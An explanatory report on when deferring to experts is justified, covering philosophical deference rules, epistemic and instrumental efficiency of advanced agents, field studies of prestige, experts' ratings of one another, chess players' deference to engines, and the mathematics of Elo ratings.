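Gaifman noticed that this rule, which takes one claim at a time, is not equivalent to the rule of adopting the expert's probabilities after learning all of them at once. The difference seems small. In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow proves exactly when the two rules differ and concludes that Gaifman's example is, in a good sense, the only such case.

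To follow the expert rule is to defer to the forecaster's information and to her judgement, meaning the way she draws conclusions from that information. Elga describes cases where only one of these deserves it. A drunk forecaster may have excellent data but draw absurd conclusions. A sober one may lack a fact that you know, for example that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If she puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent, you should not copy her, but you can still ask what she would think if she knew about the clouds. Elga calls an advisor whom you treat in this way a guru:

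P(H | the advisor's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is your extra information. The philosopher Ned Hall had made a similar correction to the rule for deferring to objective chances.

Once B has looked at the board, he is in the cloud-seeder's position. Suppose B favours White and A favours Black. A, who has not heard B's opinion, gives a probability of 0.2 that White is winning. B should set his own probability at 12/44, or about 0.27, as A would if she knew B's answer and his record. If B only has to say who is winning, he should say Black either way. But a bet that wins £3 if White is winning and loses £1 otherwise is worth taking at 0.27 and not at 0.2. So if a person can have only one of the two opinions, A's is better for every decision, but B can still go wrong by copying A's probabilities after forming an opinion of his own.

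Elga thinks experts and gurus in the full sense are rare. He would believe his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would decide she had gone mad. People should not completely trust even a perfect advisor, because they can be wrong about which advisors are good.

### Handing over every decision

The expert rule breaks down for any expert who might be unsure that she is the expert. Suppose a patient decides to adopt all the opinions of the best diagnostician in the hospital, whoever that is. It might be Dr Adams, who is only 70 per cent sure that she is the best. On the supposition that Adams is the best, the patient must be certain that she is. But Adams isn't certain, so the patient cannot share all her opinions.

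A common repair, close to Elga's guru rule, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) object in *Deference Done Better* that this permits deference to people who are reliably wrong. In their example, there are two possibilities, and the supposed expert always gives the true one a probability of only 0.2. A novice who thinks the two are equally likely can still count as deferring to her under the repaired rule, because the rule depends only on what she would think if she learned that she was the expert. Yet if she placed a £1 bet for him at even odds, she would be sure to lose it.

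Dorst and colleagues propose that to defer to someone is to prefer that their probabilities, rather than your own, guide any decision you might face, as if you were giving them power of attorney. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For B to totally trust A, it must be true of every quantity X and every number t that

E_B(X | E_A(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

where E_A(X) is A's estimate of X and E_B is B's. In words, if B learns that A's estimate is at least t, his own must be at least t as well. The same must hold for low estimates, with "at most" in place of "at least". B does not have to copy A's number, only to end up on the same side of the line. The reliably wrong expert fails this test, since news that she thinks one possibility likely shows that it is false. B meets it with respect to A before he has looked at the board. Afterwards he fails it, because when A puts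 White at 0.2 he still thinks that the chance is 0.27.

Two weaker conditions are not enough. The first is that B's probability equals the average of the probabilities he thinks A may have. The novice meets this condition even with the expert who is always wrong, since her 0.2 and 0.8 average to his 0.5. The second is that B follows A's high or low confidence in every claim, including conditional ones. Dorst and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible outcomes. The novice gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and he follows the expert on every claim in the required way. A bet that gains 29, loses 3 or loses 13 in those respective outcomes looks good to the expert whichever of three possible sets of opinions she holds. But the novice expects the bet to lose 0.26, so he would not let her decide whether to take it.

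Dorst and colleagues prove that B has Total Trust in A's estimate of a quantity if and only if he expects it to be more accurate than his own by every reasonable measure (or equally accurate, if he is sure that the two estimates are the same). A measure is reasonable if people get their best expected score by reporting what they really think. Expecting A to be more accurate by just one such measure, such as squared error, does not guarantee Total Trust. This result favours the view that peers defer to A because A is better. Deference makes sense when somebody expects A's estimates to be closer to the truth, and how close they are does not depend on who defers.

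Nearly all such trust covers only some questions. Dorst and colleagues observe that people defer to their political opponents about what a favourite news channel reported, but not about whether the report was true. The boundaries are rough because, as Elga notes, almost any fact might turn out to bear on the weather. *Local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that builds on *Deference Done Better*, gives an example. You think there is a 40 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and Alice, a forecaster, will announce 0, 25, 75 or 100 per cent. If you learn only that her figure is at least 75 per cent, yours becomes 75 per cent. If you learn that it is exactly 75 per cent, yours becomes 70, because you know that Alice is slightly overconfident at that point. You would still do better to let Alice place every bet on rain than to rely on your own 40 per cent, but it would be best to hear her forecast,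 correct it and then decide. So a weaker judge may have something to add to a stronger one's opinion, though experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

### Efficiency relative to someone

An agent is efficient relative to you within a domain if it makes no errors that you could systematically predict. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* applies this idea separately to beliefs and to actions. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction in which its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of.

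Epistemic efficiency allows for large errors. A very advanced AI might badly misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high. If you could work that out, so could the AI, and it would correct the estimate. Arbital mainly compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares. These can be wrong, sometimes by a lot, but hardly anybody can reliably predict that a large company's share price will change by 10 per cent over the next month.

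This closely resembles the expert rule, with estimates in place of probabilities. If you learn that an efficient agent's estimate is x, your own estimate should also be x, since otherwise you could predict which way it had erred. Efficiency requires that you cannot predict this even after you hear the estimate. Nobody can tell which way the reliably wrong expert will err before she speaks, but anyone who knows she is reliably wrong can tell once she favours one answer. Efficiency is also a stricter standard than Total Trust. Alice is not efficient relative to you, because you can predict that her 75 per cent is five points too high, yet you have reason to leave every bet on rain to her. A is also not efficient relative to B once B has an opinion that A has not heard.

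Instrumental efficiency is easiest to see in chess programs. An amateur watching a program from 1985 might notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* explains that an ordinary player can find no such habit in a program from 2015. He can explain a move only by saying that it was likely to lead to a win. If a move surprises him, he should conclude that it has an advantage he missed, or that his own choice was worse than he thought. A grandmaster with hours to study the position might still find a real mistake, so the same program could be efficient relative to the amateur but not to the grandmaster.

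Yudkowsky uses instrumental efficiency to test predictions about superintelligent machines. If someone predicts that such a machine would follow one plan, and we can see another that would achieve more of its goal, the prediction is probably wrong. The machine might not follow our plan either, because there may be an even better one that we have missed.

Share prices can be close to epistemically efficient even though the companies behind them are not instrumentally efficient. Share prices often rise when companies dismiss chief executives whose mistakes investors had recognised for years. The mistakes continued because investors had no way to profit from correcting them.

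In the comments on Arbital, Christiano objects that efficiency relative to humans roughly means being smarter than them in every way, and that few of the things people care about change at that point, since an AI system could be valuable or dangerous well before then. Yudkowsky replies that efficiency is a plausible result of enough cognitive power, and a short way to answer people who expect a very capable AI to overlook something obvious, but he grants that it is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. It is certainly stronger than necessary for comparing two agents, since B has good reason to take A's answer over his own even though she falls short of efficiency.

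### Sharing beliefs and handing over choices

The power of attorney that Dorst and colleagues describe is unusual because the decision is based on the expert's probabilities but your aims. Real experts also have aims of their own. Suppose a surgeon correctly believes that an operation has a 70 per cent chance of curing a patient's pain and a 10 per cent chance of damaging her voice. An office worker who thinks the damage would be twice as bad as the cure would be good should have the operation, since 0.7 is more than 0.1 × 2. A singer who thinks it would be ten times as bad should refuse, since 0.7 is less than 0.1 × 10. Both patients can fully accept the surgeon's figures, but a surgeon who judged the outcomes as the office worker does would make the wrong choice for the singer.

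Accepting someone's stated beliefs also requires some trust in their motives. A mechanic who earns money from each repair may know exactly what is wrong with a car and still exaggerate the problem, so the customer may not have reason to defer to what he says even though his judgement deserves deference. Instrumental efficiency offers even less protection against bad motives, because it is defined by the agent's own preferences. A chess opponent who is instrumentally efficient relative to you will find better moves than you can and use them to beat you.

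When two players consult as partners, both want to win the game, so accepting the stronger partner's assessment is much the same as letting him choose the move. When two agents have different aims, one agent's refusal to let the other choose is weak evidence about which is more capable. For example, a singer whose priorities differ from her surgeon's may refuse an operation and still think the surgeon is the best in the city.

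## Whom peers defer to, and whether they choose the best performers

Anthropologists and psychologists have studied whom people defer to in villages, clubs and online games, mostly to test a theory of prestige. A smaller body of research compares experts' opinions of one another with their accuracy on questions with known answers.

### Prestige as payment for the chance to learn

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, define prestige as the deference that skilled people receive in return for giving others access to them. They argue that people who learn from others do best if they copy the most successful person available, and copy more faithfully if they can spend time with that person. Natural selection therefore favoured people who ingratiated themselves with skilled people to gain that access. Thomas Morgan, an anthropologist interviewed for ASU News' *From leadership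 to influencers* (2026), compares prestige to a "talent marketplace" in which people turn skill into status.

People also give way to those they fear, but unwillingly and with no wish to learn from them. Researchers on prestige call this "dominance", but "coercion" is a safer word because it avoids confusion with the unrelated idea of dominance across a list of tasks.

A beginner often cannot judge skill directly. For example, a skilled hunter of large, widely scattered animals may come home with nothing for weeks through bad luck. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the theory and its tests, describes a shortcut that Henrich and Gil-White proposed, which is to copy the people whom others already watch, help and imitate. This takes little effort, but it works only if somebody has judged skill by some other means.

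The theory requires skilled people to have more prestige, but few field studies have tested this against measured skill. The most direct test was among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues asked people to rank photographs of local hunters, then tested the hunters themselves. Those with better reputations had better aim with a bow, could pull a heavier bow and recognised more animal calls, but their eyesight was no sharper. The tests covered parts of hunting rather than the amount of meat a man brings home, but they did not depend on anyone's opinion.

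Results from the Tsimane, who live in the Bolivian Amazon, are harder to interpret. Reyes-García and colleagues asked villagers to list the important men and explain their choices. Villagers gave a formal position as the reason for 72 per cent of nominations, and knowledge for only 2.5 per cent. Men nominated for personal qualities knew no more than others about medicinal plants. But "important" can mean powerful rather than admired, and the researchers counted the most common answer about each plant as correct, though it may have been wrong. In another study of the Tsimane, von Rueden and colleagues found that good hunters received much more respect but had no more influence when the village settled disputes. Men with more schooling and better Spanish had more influence in those disputes. Villagers seem to have kept admiring hunting skill after it became less useful, while following people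 with skills the village now needed.

Studies in Fiji found that people named women with a reputation for wisdom as knowing the most about medicinal plants. Both measures are opinions, so they cannot show that the women knew more. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that the existing studies do not establish whether prestige correlates with skill.

### Admiring someone and choosing them

Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, tested 30 groups of five people in Cornwall who already knew one another from groups such as sports clubs, bands and businesses. Each person answered 40 general-knowledge questions alone, and then the group spent ten minutes agreeing on joint answers. Members then voted in secret for one of the others to answer a bonus round, with £500 for the group whose representative did best. Finally, they rated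 one another's prestige, including how far the group respected and admired each person.

People with higher quiz scores did not receive higher prestige ratings. Likeable people did, and so did people whom the group had named beforehand as influential, such as team captains. Yet members voted for people who had scored well, although nobody had seen the scores, so they could tell who knew the answers. In the researchers' statistical model, about four extra correct answers roughly doubled a person's odds of being nominated, other things being equal.

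Prestige ratings are therefore a poor substitute for asking people whose judgement they would take. The voters also had unusually good evidence, since they had just discussed the same kind of questions together and stood to gain from choosing well. Even so, they wrongly favoured men, and some groups missed out on a good candidate as a result. Other things being equal, women's odds of nomination were only a little over a third of men's, although women had scored no worse.

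### Whether prestige spreads to other domains

Henrich and Gil-White wrote that prestige can be limited to a domain, but also that prestigious people "are influential even beyond their domain of expertise". They attributed this wider influence to the difficulty of knowing why someone succeeds. An apprentice who cannot tell whether a hunter owes his success to his bow, his sleep or his lucky charm may copy all three, and his opinions as well. A simpler possibility is that traits such as perseverance or general intelligence help in many domains, which would make someone who is good at one thing a reasonable person to ask about another.

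*The Big Man Mechanism*, a paper on prestige and leadership, cites research in which players on university sports teams sought advice on many topics from prestigious team-mates. Young children were more selective in a study by Chudek and colleagues, which showed three- and four-year-olds two adults, one of whom attracted bystanders' attention. The children tended to share that adult's preferences, but when she had attracted attention while choosing foods, they followed her on foods and not on artefacts.

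Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, ran a larger test with 397 adults, who took an online quiz in groups. The questions covered geography, art history, languages and the weights of objects. In the first 60 questions, players who did not want to answer could see the other players' scores on that topic and choose someone to copy. They chose the top scorer about 96 per cent of the time. In the last 40 questions, the scores were hidden, and players could see only how often others had copied each person earlier. The experiment used this as its measure of prestige, which reflected real success because players had based their earlier copying on scores.

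When players could choose which prestige scores to see, they strongly preferred scores from the same topic to scores from all topics together, and preferred either to scores from a different topic. Prestige carried over from one topic to another mainly when the only alternative was a random identity number. Players then chose the scores from a different topic, but they copied on only 7 per cent of questions, compared with 14 to 20 per cent in the other conditions.

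A player's total score across all four topics was sometimes a better guide to later performance on a topic than their earlier score on that topic. Second-round geography scores had a correlation of 0.59 with first-round total scores, but only 0.47 with first-round geography scores, probably because the total came from four times as many questions. The players never saw these correlations and had to guess how closely the topics were related. Brand and colleagues suggest that people make the same guess in ordinary life, and guess worse about unfamiliar subjects. For example, somebody who knows little science may ask a biologist about physics, while another scientist would look for a physicist.

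People may also go by prestige even when they could use results. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues in which players designed virtual arrowheads and could copy one another's designs. Even when scores became available, players relied about equally on the scores and on how long others had looked at each design, although viewing times were unrelated to success. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* reports a later online task in which people behaved more sensibly, relying on prestige least when information about success was freely available.

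### Experts' ratings of one another

Professionals might judge one another better than villagers or quiz players do. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, animal health and related fields, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After introducing themselves, the participants privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would answer questions about the workshop's topic. They then estimated five to ten quantities that the organisers could check, discussed their estimates and answered again.

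The experts agreed closely about who was likely to do well. Their self-ratings correlated at 0.85 overall with the average rating from their peers, even though some groups were mostly strangers who had heard one another speak for about a minute. People with more years of experience received higher ratings in every workshop. The table shows how the ratings compared with experience and accuracy. The original figures correlate ratings with error. The signs in the last two columns are reversed here, so a positive number means that higher-rated experts were more accurate.

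| Workshop | Experts | Rating and experience | Rating and accuracy, first answers | Rating and accuracy, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

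None of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that peers' opinions cannot identify the accurate experts, and that the only way to find them is to test them. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. Nine of the twelve correlations are clearly positive, as expected, or close to it, and their average, weighted by group size, is about 0.18 both before and after discussion. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so each workshop was too small to detect a moderate relationship. Five to ten questions also measure accuracy only roughly, which makes any real relationship look weaker. The safest reading is that a high rating was a slight sign of accuracy at best, and much less informative than the experts' agreement about the ratings would suggest.

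Following the most respected person was also rarely the best policy. The group's average estimate after discussion was usually about as accurate as that person's first answers, or more accurate. In the risk-analysis workshop, however, the most respected expert was the second most accurate and did slightly better than the average.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports on 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The 55 who had previously been asked for expert advice on the reef were not clearly more accurate than the 21 who had not, and professors and doctors were not clearly more accurate than people without those titles. However, those who had published at least one report or paper were better at judging how uncertain their estimates were.

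If peers are unreliable and nobody knows the right answers, one can still check whether an expert's judgements hang together. Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues (2002), in *Performance-based assessment of expertise*, proposed dividing how much an expert's judgements vary between different cases by how much they vary when the same case comes up again:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

The CWS index is named after Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau. It gives a high score to a doctor who rates mild and severe cases very differently and gives nearly the same rating when she sees a case twice. Rating every patient alike, or rating the same case differently each time, leads to a low score. The index doesn't require colleagues' opinions, but it also doesn't show whether the ratings are correct. A doctor who always rated tall patients as more seriously ill would score well because she distinguished between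 patients consistently, even though her ratings were wrong.

Peer opinion probably tracks performance best where peers can soon see who was right. Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters make predictions under their own names and learn within days whether they were correct. A Hadza hunter's neighbours see what he brings back, and members of the quiz groups in Cornwall heard one another reason. But a specialist who estimates how fast a weed will spread may wait years to learn whether she was right, and her colleagues may never find out, so they have little to judge her by except her experience and manner.

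Expertise can even make people more responsive to prestige in domains where no outcome ever shows whether a judgment was right. In a study that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, Verpooten and Dewitte showed portraits to art experts and to members of the public, and told some of them that the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Being told this made the experts appreciate the pictures more, but had little effect on the public. The experts may have taken the museum's choice as evidence of quality, or they may have been following fashion, and no later result could show which.

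### The reputation of John von Neumann

Colleagues' regard for the mathematician John von Neumann is among the best-known examples of deference between scientists. Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics who went to school with him in Budapest, also knew Planck, Heisenberg, Dirac and Einstein. In his memoirs, *The Recollections of Eugene P. Wigner* (1992, with Andrew Szanton), he recalled that none of them had a mind as quick as von Neumann's, and that nobody contradicted him when he said so in their presence.

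People often repeat Wigner's remark about von Neumann's quickness without adding that he thought Einstein had the deeper understanding and the more original mind. Wigner was comparing the two men on at least two dimensions and ranked a different man first on each. His testimony is good evidence that von Neumann was exceptionally quick, since Wigner had worked among the people he was comparing and could follow what they did. It is weaker evidence about who was the better scientist. Wigner was also an old friend of von Neumann's speaking decades later, and the others may have stayed silent out of politeness.

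Some of the other stories are less reliable. Paul Halmos, von Neumann's former assistant, retold one in his 1973 essay *The Legend of John von Neumann*, about a puzzle in which a fly travels back and forth between two approaching bicycles. The puzzle has a short solution, but von Neumann, who answered at once, supposedly said he had simply summed the infinite series. Stories like this can spread just because they fit his reputation.

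### Chess players and their engines

In a chess club, everybody can see who wins. The townspeople in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* who call Neumann their champion have good reason to, since he kept beating Humman until Humman refused to play him. Public results also explain how professional players came to defer to chess engines, which could not have earned deference through charm or seniority.

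*When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) examines how chess players came to defer to engines, drawing on interviews, forums and about 271 hours of commentary on world championships and their qualifying tournaments between 2013 and 2024. When Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he suspected that a human player had secretly helped the machine. This was plausible because programs then calculated far better than people but had a poorer sense of long-term strategy. For some years afterwards, a grandmaster working with an engine carried more authority than either did alone. Professionals now accept that they cannot improve on the best engines' judgement of a position.

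Commentators took longer to adjust, though not because they doubted the engines. At the 2013 world championship they worked without one to give a human view of the game, and viewers with a computer at home could immediately see the commentators' mistakes. From 2014, broadcasts displayed a bar showing which side the engine rated as better and by how much, but not the move it recommended. Commentators now usually start from the bar, and withdraw or soften an opinion that conflicts with the engine's evaluation. When they praise a move that the engine does not rate highly, they tend to add that it is good "practically speaking" or "from a human point of view". Anicker counted the first phrase 24 times. Players measure the quality of a game by its "accuracy", meaning how closely the moves match the engine's choices.

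Chess commentators defer strongly to engines, but they all see the same evaluation bar and would look foolish if they ignored it. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence of the engines' capability beyond the engines' own results.

Players also adopted the engines' ideas. Chess teachers had traditionally warned against advancing the pawns at the board's edge early in the game. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, often advanced them early, as did Leela, a similar program. Grandmasters took up the idea almost immediately. Some probably understood why it worked, and others may have copied it because their rivals did.

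Go provides better evidence of whether play improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose significantly after programs surpassed the best humans. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that players learned from the programs. Because a program graded the moves, a professional who reproduced a program's moves from memory would score well even without understanding them.

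Professional chess players memorise long sequences of opening moves from engine analysis. One French grandmaster faced a prepared piece sacrifice on move 18 of his favourite opening. But Anicker reports that players often do not fully understand the lines they have learned, and make mistakes soon after an opponent leaves them. A commentator at the 2024 world championship called the gap between a player's computer preparation and his own understanding "terrible". Some grandmasters exploit this gap by deliberately playing a slightly worse move early on. They accept the engine's evaluation of the move, but play it because it forces the opponent to think for himself.

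## Chess records: ranking players by results and by moves

Most rankings of chess players use the results of their games. Because chess engines are now stronger than every human player, researchers can also rank players by comparing their moves with an engine's.

### From results to Elo ratings

The Elo system is based on the Bradley–Terry model for paired comparisons. As Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan explain in *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, the model assumes that one number can describe a player's strength, and that expected results depend only on how two players' numbers compare. In its simplest form, players A and B have positive strengths s_A and s_B, and

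P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A player with a strength of 3 should therefore beat a player with a strength of 1 three times in four. To get the Elo formula, write each strength as a power of ten, s = 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by 10^(R_A/400) gives

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where E_A is A's expected score per game. The 400 is a convention, which makes a lead of 400 points equal to odds of 10 to 1.

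Tessa used this method to work out the rating Humman would need for his boast to be true. A player rated 2330 is 70 points below Assi's 2400. Since 70/400 is 0.175 and 10^0.175 is about 1.5, the player's expected score against Assi is 1/2.5, or 0.40. If Humman's rating were really 1600, he would be 800 points behind, the odds against him would be 100 to 1, and he could expect about one point from a hundred games.

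An expected score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, which correspond to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. Adding gaps multiplies the odds, so if Neumann is 191 points above Humman, and Humman is 191 points above Chimzee, Neumann's odds against Chimzee should be 9 to 1, and his expected score 0.90. The model predicts this even if Neumann and Chimzee have never met. The prediction could be wrong, and would be badly wrong if the three men formed a cycle, with Chimzee usually beating Neumann.

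An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it is different from the chance of winning. A player with an expected score of 0.75 might win three-quarters of his games and lose the rest, or win half and draw half. In late 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then the leading engine, winning 28 and drawing 72. Although AlphaZero lost no games, its score of 64 per cent corresponds to a rating lead of only about 100 points.

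After each game, the system adjusts a player's rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

With K set to 10, a player rated 2330 who meets one rated 2400 gains six points for a win and one for a draw, and loses four for a defeat. If the ratings are right, these changes cancel out in the long run. A large K makes ratings change too much after a few results, while a small K makes them slow to reflect a real change in strength. According to CHANCE's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the International Chess Federation (FIDE) sets K at 40 for new players and 10 for experienced players rated above 2400.

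The rating estimates a player's "true strength" in Elo's model. The player's strength in any particular game can be higher or lower than this, as ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* explains.

### How well ratings predict results

*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) uses 3.9 million tournament games played at slow time limits between 2015 and 2023 to estimate how often players of given ratings win, draw and lose. The table compares the formula with the paper's estimates for the years before the Covid pandemic. In each range, the lower figure is for pairs with an average rating of 1700 and the higher is for pairs averaging 2300.

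| Rating gap | Favourite's expected score by the formula | Favourite's estimated actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| 150 | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.72 |

At every level, the higher-rated player scored more than half the points, and the advantage grew with the rating gap. The ratings therefore put players in the right order on average, but the formula overstated the favourite's advantage. After the pandemic, players rated 200 points above their opponents scored one to three percentage points less than before.

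The error grows with the rating gap. By the formula, a player 400 points ahead should score about 91 per cent. The actual score was 87 per cent in 2008–2012 and 79 per cent in 2021–2023, according to figures from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas that Chess.com published in *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy*. An analysis published by ChessBase found the same bias in 266,000 games from 1994 to 2001, when a favourite who performed normally would lose rating points.

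The worst errors involve weaker players. According to *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, every shortfall of more than three percentage points in Sonas's figures for 2008–2012 involved at least one player rated below 2000. But about 85 per cent of listed players are rated below 2000, so most chess is played at that level.

One cause is that ratings are uncertain. *Do You Want to Know a Secret* (2018), an earlier post on the same blog, explains why this makes any formula with the usual S-shaped curve overestimate the favourite's chances. Suppose two players' ratings differ by 200 points, but the true gap is equally likely to be 0 or 400. The favourite's expected score is the average of 0.50 and 0.91, or about 0.70, but the formula gives 0.76 for a gap of 200. Because the curve flattens as it rises, the favourite's expected score falls more if the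 true gap is 0 than it rises if the gap is 400.

Another cause is that young players can improve faster than their ratings. A girl rated 1500 who already plays like a 1700 takes points from her opponents, whose ratings fall although they play as well as before. FIDE tried to correct this deflation in March 2024 with changes that Sonas largely proposed and describes in his *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024). The reform raised ratings below 2000, adding 120 points at 1700 and fewer closer to 2000. A 2000-rated player's expected score against someone previously rated 1700 therefore fell from 0.85 to 0.74. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) says that actual scores should now match the federation's table. This is the reform's intended effect, which the paper does not test.

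A single number also leaves out useful information. In *Support vector comparison machines* (2014), which used 1.8 million games by 54,205 players, a program that learned from several statistics about each player predicted results more accurately than Elo ratings did. The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to Elo, because every player started with a rating of 1200 instead of their real one.

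Even accurate ratings predict averages much better than they predict single events. If A has a 60 per cent chance of beating B in each game and there are no draws, B will still win more games than A in about one in six ten-game matches.

### Separate pools and shared improvement

The Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave its predictions unchanged. A rating therefore has no meaning outside the pool of players whose results produced it. If two chess clubs never play each other, a champion rated 1800 in one may be far stronger than a champion with the same rating in the other.

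Games between the pools can connect them. When Assi visits Humman's club, his FIDE rating could in principle link the club's players to the rest of the chess world, but he wins every game, and the rating gap that best fits a perfect score is infinite. Even a hundred straight wins would show only that he was probably at least 600 points ahead. FIDE's rules also limit what it can learn from such mismatches. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* explains that FIDE treats any gap of more than 400 points as 400, so over 100 games against somebody rated a thousand points lower, it expects the stronger player to score 92 out of 100.

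Elo ratings also cannot show an improvement that all players share, because it leaves the differences between them unchanged. Ben-Moshe and Genesove think they have found an example. Stockfish 12, a free engine released in September 2020, was the first version to evaluate positions with a neural network and was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor in games between engines. In human tournaments, draws rose from about 24 per cent of games before the pandemic to about 28 per cent afterwards, while the distribution of ratings changed little. The rise was about the same in repeat games between the same two players with the same colours.

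Stronger players draw more often, so the extra draws may mean that people were playing better. Players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2144 before it, and players rated 1700 drew about as often as those previously rated 1906. But Ben-Moshe and Genesove did not have the moves or any record of who used an engine, and they accept that players may have become more cautious instead. A 200-point improvement across a whole group of club players in so short a time would be very large, which is a reason to take the caution explanation seriously.

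### People against machines

In 1968 the International Master David Levy bet that no computer would defeat him at chess within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, though he lost a game. According to Regan's *Chess and Informatics* (2017), a program first earned a master's rating in 1981, and the program HiTech beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker in a match in 1988.

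Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997, by 3.5 to 2.5, was weak evidence that it was the stronger player. If two equal players drew half their games, each would have about a 39 per cent chance of scoring at least 3.5 out of 6. Leading humans still drew matches with computers several years later. Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew a six-game match with Deep Junior in 2003. But in 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5.5 to 0.5. Under the same assumption of equal players, a given player would score that well only about three times in a thousand. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then the world champion, by 4 to 2, and top players soon lost interest in matches on equal terms.

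Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives Kasparov's 1997 rating as 2795 and the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's, as 2882. The best engines now have ratings above 3600. If human and engine ratings were directly comparable, Carlsen at his peak would be 718 points below an engine rated 3600 and could expect about 1.6 points from a hundred games against it, or roughly three draws and 97 losses. But engines get their ratings almost entirely from playing other engines, and they have rarely played humans since becoming stronger than them. The engines are almost certainly much stronger, but the 718-point gap is a rough guess.

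### Handicap games

A handicap can help measure the gap between two players when one would otherwise win nearly every game. The stronger player might start without a pawn or a knight, or have less time to think. Assi in effect gave Humman a handicap by dividing his attention, and the extra stones in Go serve the same purpose.

In January 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a different advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves at the start. Komodo won one game and drew the other three. Leela's developers have since trained versions of it to start games without a knight, a rook or a queen, and grandmasters have played against these versions online.

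To measure a gap this way, one first has to find the handicap that makes the contest even. If an engine scores 50 per cent against grandmasters when it starts without a knight, its advantage in skill is worth about one knight at that level. To convert this into rating points, equally rated grandmasters could play each other with one of them starting without a knight. If the player with the extra knight scores 85 per cent, the knight is worth 400 × log₁₀(0.85/0.15), or about 300 points.

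The calculation has to use grandmasters because the value of a knight depends on who is playing. Beginners often give away a knight by accident, so starting with an extra one helps them less. Even with grandmasters, the conversion is approximate because an engine may be better or worse than a human at playing from behind.

Playing without a piece is also a different domain from ordinary chess. Most engines look for the move that leads to the best position if the opponent replies well. When they start without a queen, every move leads to a lost position, and they may not try to set traps that a weak opponent would fall into. A modest club player can sometimes beat an ordinary engine that starts without its queen, but might still lose to a grandmaster who gave up a queen and set traps. The Leela versions address this weakness, so a match against one of them measures the gap in skill at handicap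 chess more fairly, though that gap may differ from the one in ordinary chess.

### Comparing moves with better ones

The other way to rank players is to compare each move they played with the move a perfect or much stronger player would choose in the same position. An engine evaluates both moves, and the difference between the evaluations is the player's loss on that move. The average loss measures the player's accuracy and does not depend on who won.

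Engines traditionally express their evaluations in pawns, so +1 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. In the invented example below, the expected scores are the same evaluations converted into points per game.

| Position | Best move, in pawns | Move played, in pawns | Best move, expected score | Move played, expected score | Loss in pawns | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
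| 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.6 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +9.0 | +7.0 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | | | **1.0** | **0.075** |

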